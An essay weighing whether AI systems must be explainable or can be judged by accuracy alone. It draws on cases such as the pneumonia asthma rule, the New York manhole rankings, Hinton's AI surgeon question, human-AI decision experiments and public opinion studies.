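A GAM or a sparse transformer may score lower than a black box when tested, but "progress" can also mean how fast a product or a whole field improves. Suppose explaining a system lowers its accuracy by one point now but helps engineers find faults, so that accuracy rises by three points a year instead of two. The explained system catches up with the black box after a year and then moves ahead. But if explanation takes up half of the engineers' time, the explained system could start level and fall further behind every year. Supporters of the black box argument say that explanation holds development back, so their case depends on how it affects the pace of improvement as well as current accuracy.

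### The record of unexplained success

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first. Then their progress leveled off, and a more general method that relied on computing power overtook them.

Many chess researchers wanted programs that used human understanding of the game, but the one that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat entries that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and standard shapes, but neural networks have replaced those programs. Sutton acknowledged that a researcher could in principle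 pursue both human knowledge and computing power, but wrote that "time spent on one is time not spent on the other".

Deep learning fits this history. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, can tell a Shih Tzu from a Pomeranian and has more than 60 million weights. Developers built larger networks without waiting for anyone to understand those weights. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* reports that Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, argued that researchers with enormous datasets could "place faith in empirical success". Like Weinberger, he thought insisting on interpretability might hold such models back.

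This record is strong evidence that a field can advance very fast without explaining its models. It is weaker evidence that explanation would have slowed the field down, because nobody knows how fast deep learning would have moved if researchers had put more effort into understanding it. Sutton's warning was about the knowledge that people put into a system, and he never mentioned explanation. The warning applies fairly directly to a model that has to reason through a list of concepts written by people, but not in the same way to a method like LIME, or to the researchers who extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero after it had taught itself to play. The point about time is harder to answer, since researchers can't use the hours they spend tracing neurons to train a bigger model.

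### Specialists are slow and expensive

An interpretable model can also take more work to build. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, accept Rudin's view that such models can often match black boxes, but add that this takes a lot of subject expertise. They therefore see a trade-off between interpretability and specialists' time. They don't measure that time, but their claim is consistent with the decades of experience behind Fair, Isaac's scorecards.

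Rudin's team, for example, helped create 2HELPS2B, a points system that uses recordings of electrical activity in the brain to predict seizures in critically ill patients. According to AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022), doctors can memorize the whole model by knowing its name, but designing it was a hard problem. If a team wants to pick six findings out of 50 and give each between one and five points, there are 15,890,700 ways to choose the findings and $5^6 = 15{,}625$ ways to assign the points, or about 250 billion possible scorecards. A computer can do most of the searching, but someone first has to write an algorithm that avoids checking every scorecard.

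Doboszewski and Elder focus mainly on the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. The astronomers collect data faster than they can analyze it. The first image, published in 2019, used observations from 2017. An image published in 2024 used data from 2018, and one published in 2025 used data from 2021. The telescopes have observed for about a week in most years, but planned upgrades would raise that to about three months a year and eventually to the whole year. Neural networks could process the data much faster, and Doboszewski and Elder see little need to make them interpretable as long as other methods can check the results.

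Proponents of the black box argument point to a search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope archive. In the first year, 11,482 volunteers looked through the images and found 1,488 asteroid trails. Researchers trained a network on the volunteers' answers and ran it on the full archive. It flagged 2,487 new trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them. Nobody needed to know how the network recognized a trail, because an astronomer could look at each candidate and decide. Nearly a third of the candidates failed that check. That error rate would be far too high for a medical test, but the astronomers lost only some time.

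In this case, demanding an explanation would have delayed the search and gained the astronomers very little, because they knew what a trail looked like and a mistake harmed nobody. When hospitals predict which patients will die, they have no such clear sign to check for, and a mistake can harm a patient.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which would save money and spare them the dangers of a hospital stay. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. Their AUC on one dataset was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02.

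The researchers also tried a method that was less accurate than the networks but produced readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A program that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that was keeping them alive.

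The researchers reasoned that if the rule-based system had found this pattern, the neural networks had surely found it too. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without those patients, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, in which case the network might advise sending them home too. So they judged the networks too risky for patients and chose logistic regression. It had learned the same false lesson about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

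A supporter of the black box argument can fairly count this as a case where explanation held back progress. On the first dataset, the hospitals would have given up 0.09 in AUC, a very large difference. However, the networks scored 0.86 on patients who had received the usual care. The networks were going to help decide who received that care, so the score didn't measure how well they would do that job.

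Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a GAM with a few interactions added:

$$\text{score} = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

The second sum contains only the most useful pairs, which the program finds itself. For pneumonia it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, and a person can view each as a colored map. Caruana and colleagues call this model a GA2M. They also tried it on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in the hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for each method.

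| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable models were the most accurate for pneumonia, and the GA2M nearly tied with boosted trees on readmission. Caruana and colleagues didn't rerun the old neural networks. If those networks still led logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, they would have roughly matched the GA2M. The comparison also leaves out the dataset on which the networks had their largest lead, so the GA2M may not have closed that gap.

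The new model learned the asthma rule all over again, and the researchers could remove it by deleting one term. Take a patient whose terms add up to $-2.0$, with invented figures. The model turns a score $s$ into a probability with

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}},$$

which gives this patient a 12 percent risk of death. If asthma contributed $-0.5$ to the score, deleting that term raises the score to $-1.5$ and the risk to 18 percent. Doctors could also decide that asthma should add to the risk and redraw the graph. They would have to choose the size of the increase themselves, because the records contain too few people with asthma who went without intensive care. The correction might also be incomplete. Wheezing is another of the 46 facts, and it could carry some of the same false reassurance.

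The graphs revealed problems that the 1990s researchers had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, perhaps because those patients received care sooner. The heart rate graph looked strange because nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had entered every normal rate as zero. Apparently nobody had checked the data for this gap, though a programmer could have found it without any model.

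People remove a pattern from a model only if it looks wrong to them. The asthma pattern was easy to spot because every doctor knows asthma is dangerous, but a false pattern that agreed with medical opinion would probably have stayed in the model. Removing a pattern that really is in the records may also lower the model's score on those records, and a team that measures progress only by that score would then see the repair as a setback.

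This history also weakens the claim that readable models always need more expert labor. For the original project, medical experts had divided each measurement into ranges by hand, with ten for age alone. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M those ranges instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The curves that the program learned from the raw numbers were more accurate than the experts' ranges and easy to read. Sutton would presumably have predicted the gain in accuracy. Training did require a lot of computing, however. The readmission model learned from 195,901 patients with 3,956 facts about each, which took two to three days on ten computers. It also had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read through, although a doctor could look up the few that mattered most for a particular patient.

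### What the engineers saw in the manholes

The pneumonia researchers used a readable model to catch a dangerous mistake. Rudin's project on New York's manholes is a better test of how explanation affects the pace of development, because it went on for years and its predictions improved during that time.

The power company Con Edison wanted to know which manholes to inspect first. The best record of past trouble was the notes that dispatchers had typed in a hurry on more than 150,000 tickets while directing repair crews. Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues (2014), in *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City*, report at least 38 spellings of "service box", a type of manhole. Different manholes could share a number, and dispatchers sometimes mistyped it. At first the university researchers couldn't read the tickets and didn't trust them. But Steve Ierome, an experienced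 engineer, believed that minor incidents such as flickering lights gave warning of serious ones nearby. He was right, and the tickets became the researchers' most useful source.

The team built a tool that the engineers nicknamed the "report card". For any manhole, it listed past incidents, inspections and cables, and the reasons for the manhole's rank. Rudin, Waltz and colleagues write in *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* that studying one manhole used to take days and still gave an incomplete result. With the tool, an expert could roughly judge a manhole's condition at a glance. In *Report cards for manholes*, Radeva, Rudin and colleagues (2009) describe how the experts' comments helped the team remove outliers and features that only seemed to predict trouble.

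Con Edison then tested the ranking on events that the researchers hadn't seen. Of the 27,212 manholes in the Bronx, 18 had a serious event in 2009, and eight of those (44 percent) were in the top tenth of the list. A random list would have caught about two. With only 18 events, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 69 percent. AIhub reports that Con Edison could have cut these events by up to 44 percent by acting on the top tenth, but that assumes every repair would have worked. The 2014 paper gives a more cautious figure. Among the 5,000 manholes that the model ranked as most vulnerable, those that received urgent repairs had about 25 percent fewer events, serious and minor, than similar ones that did not.

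Better data made a new kind of prediction possible, which is the clearest sign of a faster pace. In 2006 the researchers could estimate which manholes were vulnerable over the long term, but not when a particular one would fail. After years of correcting the data, they built a second model that made reasonably accurate short-term predictions.

Rudin, who worked on the project, gives interpretability much of the credit, but it is hard to separate the effect of the readable model from that of everything around it. The report card put scattered records in one place, which would have helped the engineers whatever model produced the ranking. A black box could have come with the same list of incidents and cables, though not with the true reasons for a manhole's rank. One component of the system was also complex, using thousands of features of the text to sort the tickets into serious events, minor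 ones and irrelevant ones. Rudin and her coauthors also thought the choice of algorithm could start to matter more if companies collected cleaner data automatically.

### Faults that nobody can find

Some projects lose time because nobody can explain the system. Griva (2022), in *To “Black Box” or not to “Black Box”?*, describes a start-up she calls TrackApp, whose software located shoppers inside a store from Wi-Fi and other radio signals. Stores could offer a discount when a customer reached a certain shelf, or control who entered the alcohol aisle. Clients liked the software's accuracy, but they worried that a wrong recommendation would damage their reputation, and they began to consider simpler products. The system's creator had left the company, and the remaining staff couldn't tell whether the system was making mistakes or why, so they tried to guess the reasons from its inputs and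 outputs. The start-up eventually brought the creator back to redesign it, and the project was late.

Griva gives no figures for the delay, and the black box may not have been the main cause, since losing the only person who understands a product would delay almost any software company. But a simpler system would have been easier for the others to take over. Griva herself isn't sure that the clients' managers needed to know how the software worked.

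The clients' hesitation is itself a problem for progress, because a model that customers refuse to use doesn't improve anything. Nautilus describes an insurance company that hired IBM to build a predictive model. Dmitry Malioutov, an IBM researcher, offered the company an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules that he could explain. The company chose the rules, though it was mathematically sophisticated and every percentage point mattered to it. This is evidence that explanation can speed up adoption, but it doesn't show that the company chose well.

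Explanation saves the most time when a system that used to work stops working. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of Sussex University had a program design a circuit to tell two tones apart. After thousands of rounds of trial and error, the circuit did this almost perfectly with fewer parts than an engineer would have used. Some of the necessary parts weren't connected to the rest. Thompson took the circuit apart and discovered that it relied on faint electromagnetic interference between neighboring components. The design failed when he copied it onto another batch of components or when the room temperature changed. Someone who knew only the test results would have had no reason to expect these failures and wouldn't have known what to fix.

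Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told Nautilus that when a system makes many decisions in a row, as a self-driving car does, it is generally hard to work out which decision caused a failure. Astronomers have a similar problem with their simulations of the black hole at the center of our galaxy. Doboszewski and Elder report that no single simulation reproduces all eleven of the properties that the astronomers checked. The physics may be incomplete, one of the measurements may be wrong, or the numerical methods may be at fault, and the astronomers can't tell which. People wrote these simulations from known equations, so they are not black boxes in the same way as a neural network, but not knowing the source of an error slows research in both cases. Although Doboszewski and Elder are content to leave some neural networks unexplained, they want researchers to look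 inside these simulations.

### When the extra work pays for itself

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose it takes $s$ extra days to make a system explainable. Finding the cause of a fault takes $d$ days without an explanation and $e$ days with one. If the team has to deal with $n$ faults, explanation saves time overall when

$$n(d - e) > s.$$

The team spends 40 extra days at the start but only one day per fault instead of six, so it breaks even at eight faults. The Hubble astronomers had little use for an explanation because they could reject a false trail without knowing its cause, but the manhole researchers had an enormous number of errors to trace.

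Nobody has measured these quantities in the projects described here, or run any of the projects both with and without explanations. Success stories are also more likely to be published, because a team that spends three months explaining a model and finds nothing wrong has little to write about. A fair experiment would give several teams the same flawed data and the same budget, require half of them to produce explanations, and count the days until each team had a system that worked on new cases.

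Such an experiment would also have to separate the effects of voluntary explanation from those of required explanation. Rudin and Caruana used explanations where they expected them to help, and could stop when they no longer did. A company that must explain every output has to continue even when the explanations are no longer useful. These cases are therefore much stronger evidence for explanation as an engineering tool than for a general requirement to explain.

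Sutton's history suggests another sensible reason for developers not to investigate every wrong answer. If next year's larger model will make a fault disappear, the days spent diagnosing it this year are wasted. Developers of language models have often been in this position.

But more data and computing would not have removed the asthma rule. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 4 percent of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, 11 percent of other patients die, and 25 percent of patients with asthma would die if hospitals sent them home. A model trained on 10,000 records might estimate the first figure as 3 or 5 percent. With ten million records from the same hospitals, its estimate would be very close to 4 percent, and it would be even more confident in recommending that these patients go home. Someone had to notice that the model treated asthma as protective,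 and a bigger network would have made that harder to see.

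## Is it enough to test what a system does?

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and could choose between two surgeons. One was a black box AI that cured 90 percent of its patients but couldn't explain how it worked, and the other was a human who cured 80 percent. He asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?"

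Hinton's question assumes the first two steps of the black box argument, that nobody can explain the AI and that the alternative is worse. It tests the third step, that the lost performance outweighs what people would gain from explanations. Out of every 1,000 patients, the AI would cure 100 more than the human, and anyone who wants to ban it has to name something worth more than those 100 recoveries. But Hinton also relied on the fourth step, because he assumed that the cure rate is all patients need to know. The Commons committee relied on the same step when it advised checking outputs.

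### Who is in the ten percent?

*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, an essay about the exchange, quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford's reply that people should talk about the patients the AI fails to cure. Suppose developers had trained the AI on too many white men, she wrote, and it consistently did worse for women and Black people. Then the right choice would depend on who the patient was.

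An average can hide large differences between groups of patients. In a hypothetical case, the AI cures 90 percent of patients overall, but it cures only 60 percent in one fifth of the patients and 97.5 percent in the rest. The human cures both groups at the same rate.

| Patients | Number | Cured by the AI | Cured by the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fifth that the AI serves badly | 200 | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) |
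| Everyone else | 800 | 780 (97.5%) | 640 (80%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) |

Patients in the first row who chose a surgeon by the average cure rate would lower their chance of a cure from 80 to 60 percent. A hospital that sent each group to the better surgeon for that group would cure 940 people, 40 more than the AI alone.

The same averages are also compatible with the opposite conclusion. If the human cured 55 percent of the first group and 86.25 percent of the second, the human's average would still be 80 percent, and the AI would be the better choice for everyone. According to the essay, this could easily happen because AI systems tend to copy the biases of the people whose work they learn from. The essay also notes that "the human surgeon" is many different teams. Some may cure more than 90 percent of their patients, and others may be good with large tumors and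 poor with small ones.

A defender of the black box can accept all of this, because the table contains only results. The hospital can discover the problem by counting cures in each group, without knowing how the AI works. The philosopher Maya Krishnan made this argument about discrimination in general, as Buijsman (2026) reports in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that checking results can work. They studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The developers had trained the program to predict the cost of a patient's care, and hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers could find this out without following the program's calculation,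 but they had to know what it was predicting.

Testing by subgroup takes many patients, however. If the badly served group has 200 people, a surgeon with a true cure rate of 80 percent would almost never cure as few as 120 of them. But if the hospital tests the AI on only 50 patients, about ten will belong to that group. A surgeon with a true cure rate of 80 percent would cure six or fewer of those ten about one time in eight, so a result that looks bad could be due to chance.

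The testers also have to know which groups to compare. Ten yes/no facts about each patient give 1,024 combinations, so a trial of 1,000 people has, on average, fewer than one patient for each. Comparing many groups also produces false alarms, since at the usual 5 percent standard about five in every hundred groups would seem to fare unusually well or badly by luck alone. An explanation can narrow the search. If engineers suspected that the AI struggled with tumors unlike those in its training data, they could test it on unusual tumors first, though they would still need the results to find out whether they were right.

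Test results also go out of date. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley 2025) describes how a system's performance can fall when conditions no longer match its training data. For example, a celebrity's illness may prompt many more people to see a doctor about a rare condition, and a diagnostic program trained before the news may handle these patients badly. Developers can retrain the program, but the new version may give a different diagnosis for the same symptoms, and the new diagnosis isn't necessarily correct. Doctors who had learned when to trust the old version then have to learn again. Hatherley thinks most existing methods of explanation are poorly suited to this problem, so the problem doesn't favor explanation over testing. But a 90 percent cure rate describes only one version of the AI and the patients it has treated so far.

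### Treatments that nobody can explain

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors have always used treatments they couldn't explain, which is what critics of black boxes find unacceptable in AI. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Nobody thinks doctors should have withheld these drugs until someone could explain them.

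London's stronger point is that trusting explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. In one trial on people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were more likely to get cancer and more likely to die than those who didn't. In both cases, doctors discovered that a plausible explanation was false by measuring what happened to patients.

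London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts know the relevant causes well enough to calculate what load a bridge will bear, so an engineer can reasonably demand an explanation. London, as quoted by Buijsman, calls it "unwarranted" to rank explanation above accuracy in medicine, where such knowledge is often missing. A less accurate system would leave some patients with undiagnosed diseases and send others for tests they don't need.

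London also reads the asthma rule differently from the researchers who found it. The records correctly showed that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often under the usual care. A hospital could safely use the prediction to find patients who needed more than the usual care. The danger came from using it to decide whom to send home, because nobody had tested it for that. London concludes that regulators should approve a system only for the decisions on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases.

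This is a good answer, but it requires far more than a single accuracy score. London wants trials that compare a system with standard care and measure what happens to patients. The 1990s neural networks had excellent scores on hospital records but had never been through such a trial. The comparison with drugs is also limited because a company may retrain its model every month, while a drug like lithium stays the same. And London's argument applies where people don't know the causes. When a bank turns down a borrower, the decision depends partly on the bank's own policy, which the bank ought to know.

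*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications from 25 journals and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable, nor any trend toward one. Those who put accuracy first cited London most prominently.

### Are human minds any better?

Defenders of black boxes argue that it is a double standard to require a machine to show how it reached a decision, because no person can do that. People can't see into a surgeon's brain, and a surgeon who explains a decision after an operation is reporting what she thinks her reasons were, which may be mistaken.

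One reply, from *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, is that knowledge of social norms makes human decisions easier to understand than an AI's. Someone who knows how a hospital works can often tell why a doctor ordered a scan, even if the doctor never says. The paper also reverses the charge of a double standard, arguing that if an outsider can work out the reason for a decision, it shouldn't matter that the decision-maker didn't supply it. So people and machines both explain themselves badly, but that doesn't make them equally hard to understand.

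*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* adds that giving reasons can affect what people do next. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that she had too little collateral. He now has a motive to treat the next applicant the same way, because otherwise someone may accuse him of inconsistency. Even if he invented the reason, it becomes more accurate as he begins to follow it. A post-hoc explanation has no such effect on a neural network. If a program like LIME reports that collateral mattered most, the network will still process the next application as it would have anyway.

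This weakens Norvig's comparison between people and machines, but only for people who are held to the reasons they give. A loan officer whose decisions nobody reviews can give inconsistent reasons for them.

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure (2021) objects in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* that the comparison puts one isolated brain next to one neural network. People usually make important decisions inside institutions such as courts, hospitals and public agencies, which require them to state their reasons and let others challenge them. A judge may not know what really moved her, but she has to write an opinion, and a higher court can overturn her decision if the reasoning is bad.

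Maclure draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that those who exercise power over others owe them reasons that people with different beliefs could all accept. He concludes that organizations should be legally required to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions affecting people's well-being, rights or opportunities. Either a computer scientist's tool or an institution can supply the explanation, and he thinks the institution's would often be more trustworthy.

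In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Michael Da Silva accepts the emphasis on institutions but uses it against Maclure. Before a new drug reaches patients, ethics boards approve the trials, regulators check whether the drug is safe and effective, and a public health system may decide whether it is worth paying for. Professional bodies also issue guidelines on when doctors should use it. These procedures give the public good reasons for using lithium without showing how it works, and Da Silva thinks they can do the same for at least lower-risk medical AI. He agrees that some products now escape proper review, but he proposes stricter review of everything, including drugs.

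Da Silva also considers a tool that has long passed every safety test on varied groups of patients. Then someone applies SHAP and gets a bizarre account of which inputs the tool relies on. He would investigate the result but keep the tool on the market. That seems right if the tests are as thorough as he imagines, but it is harder to accept if they covered only one hospital for six months.

His argument is strongest as a justification for adopting a system. A patient whom the system has misdiagnosed may agree that the hospital was right to buy it and still want to know what went wrong in her case. Drug regulators don't have to answer that kind of question about lithium, because a doctor decides which patients get it and can explain why.

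Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, goes further than Da Silva in doubting that accounts of a model's workings help the public. Some explanations tell people what to change, like the one about the extra 200 dollars of income. Pamuk imagines a child-protection program that tells parents how to keep their child, which might mean quitting alcohol or moving to a new home. The parents would have little choice but to obey and couldn't question whether the advice made sense, so the explanation would give the state more power over them. Pamuk thinks governments should instead justify the whole system in terms the public can judge, including who benefits and who loses. One of her cases is the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It used schools' past results to adjust pupils' grades, and many people were furious about this rule even though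 they could understand it.

### Accurate advice and bad decisions

All these replies argue that people deserve reasons even if reasons don't improve results. Buijsman tries to defend explanation on its opponents' own terms, by asking only which arrangement leads to better decisions. In high-stakes work an AI usually advises a person, who then decides. The accuracy that matters is therefore that of the two together:

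$$T = a\,h_1 + (1-a)\,h_0.$$

Here $a$ is the share of cases in which the AI is right, $h_1$ is how often the person ends up with the right answer when the AI is right, and $h_0$ is how often they do when it is wrong. In an invented example, an AI is right 90 percent of the time and its user has stopped paying attention. The user gets 98 percent of the cases the AI gets right ($h_1 = 0.98$) but catches only 10 percent of its mistakes ($h_0 = 0.1$), so their joint accuracy is 89.2 percent. Another user stays alert, with $h_1 = 0.95$ and $h_0 = 0.7$, and reaches a joint accuracy of 90 percent with an AI that is right only 80 percent of the time.

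In a 2022 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 job candidates. Buijsman reports that recruiters with an 85 percent accurate AI did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate one. The recruiters with the more accurate AI also spent less time on each candidate and clicked through less of the material.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject advice that is usually right. Max Schemmer and colleagues asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was right 86 percent of the time. Participants scored 55.5 percent without the AI and 53.9 percent with it. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time.

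In a study of 758 management consultants, those who used GPT-4 did 40 percent better on a creative product task but 23 percent worse on a business problem that the model handled badly. A short training session on how to use the model made the business results worse, with trained users scoring 29 percent below consultants who worked without AI and untrained users 16 percent below. Buijsman suspects that the trained users copied the model's answers more readily.

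These experiments show that an accurate AI can lead to poor decisions, but not that an explanation would help. The evidence on that is mixed, as Buijsman acknowledges. Several studies gave people the most common kinds of explanation, such as a list of the features that mattered most or the changes that would have reversed the answer, but their decisions improved little or not at all. Buijsman replies that participants in some of these studies couldn't predict the AI's behavior any better either, so the supposed explanations probably hadn't explained anything. This may be true, but a hospital buying an explanation tool today will mostly find tools of that kind.

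Explanations worked better when researchers designed them to make a particular answer easy to check. In experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023 and by Sander de Jong and colleagues in 2025, such explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice. In a 2024 study by Nicolas Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave some of them only answers and gave others explanations as well. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped. The explanations may have made people less efficient while the chatbot was reliable, but they offered some protection after it became unreliable.

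Buijsman also argues that institutions use reasons to correct themselves. A bank may refuse a loan because it had the wrong income on file, because it lacked some information, or because it reasoned badly from correct facts. The applicant can fix the first two problems if she can see her data, but to dispute the reasoning she has to know what it was. Developers likewise need to know why a system failed so that they can prevent the same failure. Sometimes the outputs make the reason obvious, as when Tesla's driving software slowed cars on the highway because it mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Most errors are harder to diagnose from outputs. Even with a good explanation, developers may have no remedy except to retrain the model with different data.

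A supporter of the black box argument could instead conclude from these experiments that perhaps people shouldn't be involved at all, since their involvement lowered accuracy from 86 percent to 54. That is sensible for hotel reviews, but riskier when the AI has serious weaknesses that its average score conceals, as Crawford's surgeon does, because nobody would be in a position to notice them. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better final results despite these difficulties, an argument based on results can't count against it.

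His own solution is to change what the AI does. At one health insurer, an AI approves the claims it scores highly, and the company pays them automatically. An employee decides every other claim without seeing any AI advice, so anyone whose claim is refused can ask a person for the reasons. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI examined each set of scans independently, and patients whom either flagged went on for more tests. This was more efficient than using the usual two radiologists and found more cancers. Another system suggests tests that would reduce a doctor's uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, a complication of blood infection. It doesn't make the diagnosis, so the doctor can explain it entirely from the test results. In these cases people benefit from an opaque AI without having to accept an unexplained refusal or diagnosis.

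### A proof that nobody has to read

In some fields people can trust each output of a black box completely. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years.

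The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The checking program starts from accepted axioms, applies fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from what came before. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, why they wrote it, or their reputation and past success. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also used computer checks to confirm the proof and a 76,000-line version posted on November 25, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

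People still have to make sure that the theorem Lean has checked is the Riemann hypothesis, which they can do by reading the statement and the definitions behind it. These are tiny compared with the proof. They also have to trust the checker, but it is far simpler than Claude, and several programs can check the same proof. Mathematicians can know that the hypothesis is true without understanding why, though they may want to understand it, and the shorter version may help them.

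Lean's proof checker addresses David Ferrucci's worry about acting on unexplained advice, because it shows whether this particular proof is right. It doesn't matter if Claude produced a hundred faulty attempts first, because the checker would have rejected them.

No program can check a loan decision in the same way. If a bank turns someone down, it never learns whether she would have repaid. If it estimates a 5 percent risk of default and lends to her, both repayment and default are compatible with the estimate. The estimate can also affect the outcome, because a high risk score may lead to a high interest rate, which makes the payments harder to keep up. Buijsman notes that accuracy itself can be hard to define when an output affects the situation it describes.

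A diagnosis can sometimes be checked, much as a mathematical result can. A biopsy, for example, can confirm that a spot on a scan is cancer. But doctors take biopsies only when something looks suspicious, so biopsies check the tumors the AI reports and don't reveal the ones it misses. Those may be found months later, when treatment is less likely to work. When doctors are deciding whether to send a pneumonia patient home, no test can show whether she would survive there.

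The difference is that a proof is deductive, so its conclusion must be true if the axioms are, while a diagnosis generalizes from past patients to a new one and can be wrong even when everyone has done their job well. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, uses the same fact to defend opaque AI in science. He argues that scientists who work without AI also generalize from limited evidence and never remove all uncertainty, so it would be unreasonable to demand full transparency before trusting an AI's results. That is a fair argument against demanding *complete* explanations, but it leaves open how much a partial explanation is worth. Any evidence about how a system reached an answer is worth more when nobody can check the answer directly than it would be for a proof.

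### What the public prefers

Hinton's question was in effect a poll, and researchers have put similar questions to the public more carefully. In February 2019, a year before he posted it, two citizens' juries met for five days each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how the 36 jurors heard experts on both sides, debated among themselves and then voted. In each of four scenarios they could choose one of three systems: one less accurate than a human expert but fully explained, one as accurate as an expert and partly explained, or one more accurate than an expert that gave no explanation.

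| Scenario | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical scenarios, the jurors overwhelmingly preferred the more accurate black box, the answer Hinton's question invites. "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won," one group said about the kidney scenario. But only nine of the 36 jurors chose the black box for recruitment, and only eight for criminal justice. Jurors thought a rejected candidate could use an explanation to improve, and they worried about biased data. They also doubted that any one candidate was the "best person for the job", and if there is no right answer, a claim of greater accuracy means little.

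The medical votes may exaggerate the preference for accuracy. The witnesses in those scenarios included a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other two scenarios, the witnesses were people who would use the systems, such as recruiters, and no juror heard from a rejected job applicant. The researchers also chose the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, so they may not match those of real systems.

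Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people. They first asked how important it was for various AI systems to be explainable, assuming the systems were accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer was 3.70 in a representative American sample and 3.68 in a British one. People cared more about explanation when the stakes were high, or when the AI allocated something scarce, such as vaccines.

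Participants then moved a slider to show their preference between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they preferred accuracy, and slightly more so when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had earlier made them want explanations. The preference was mild and opinions varied a great deal. In the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, based on the published statistics. It is surprising that the preference wasn't stronger, since an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well someone explains it.

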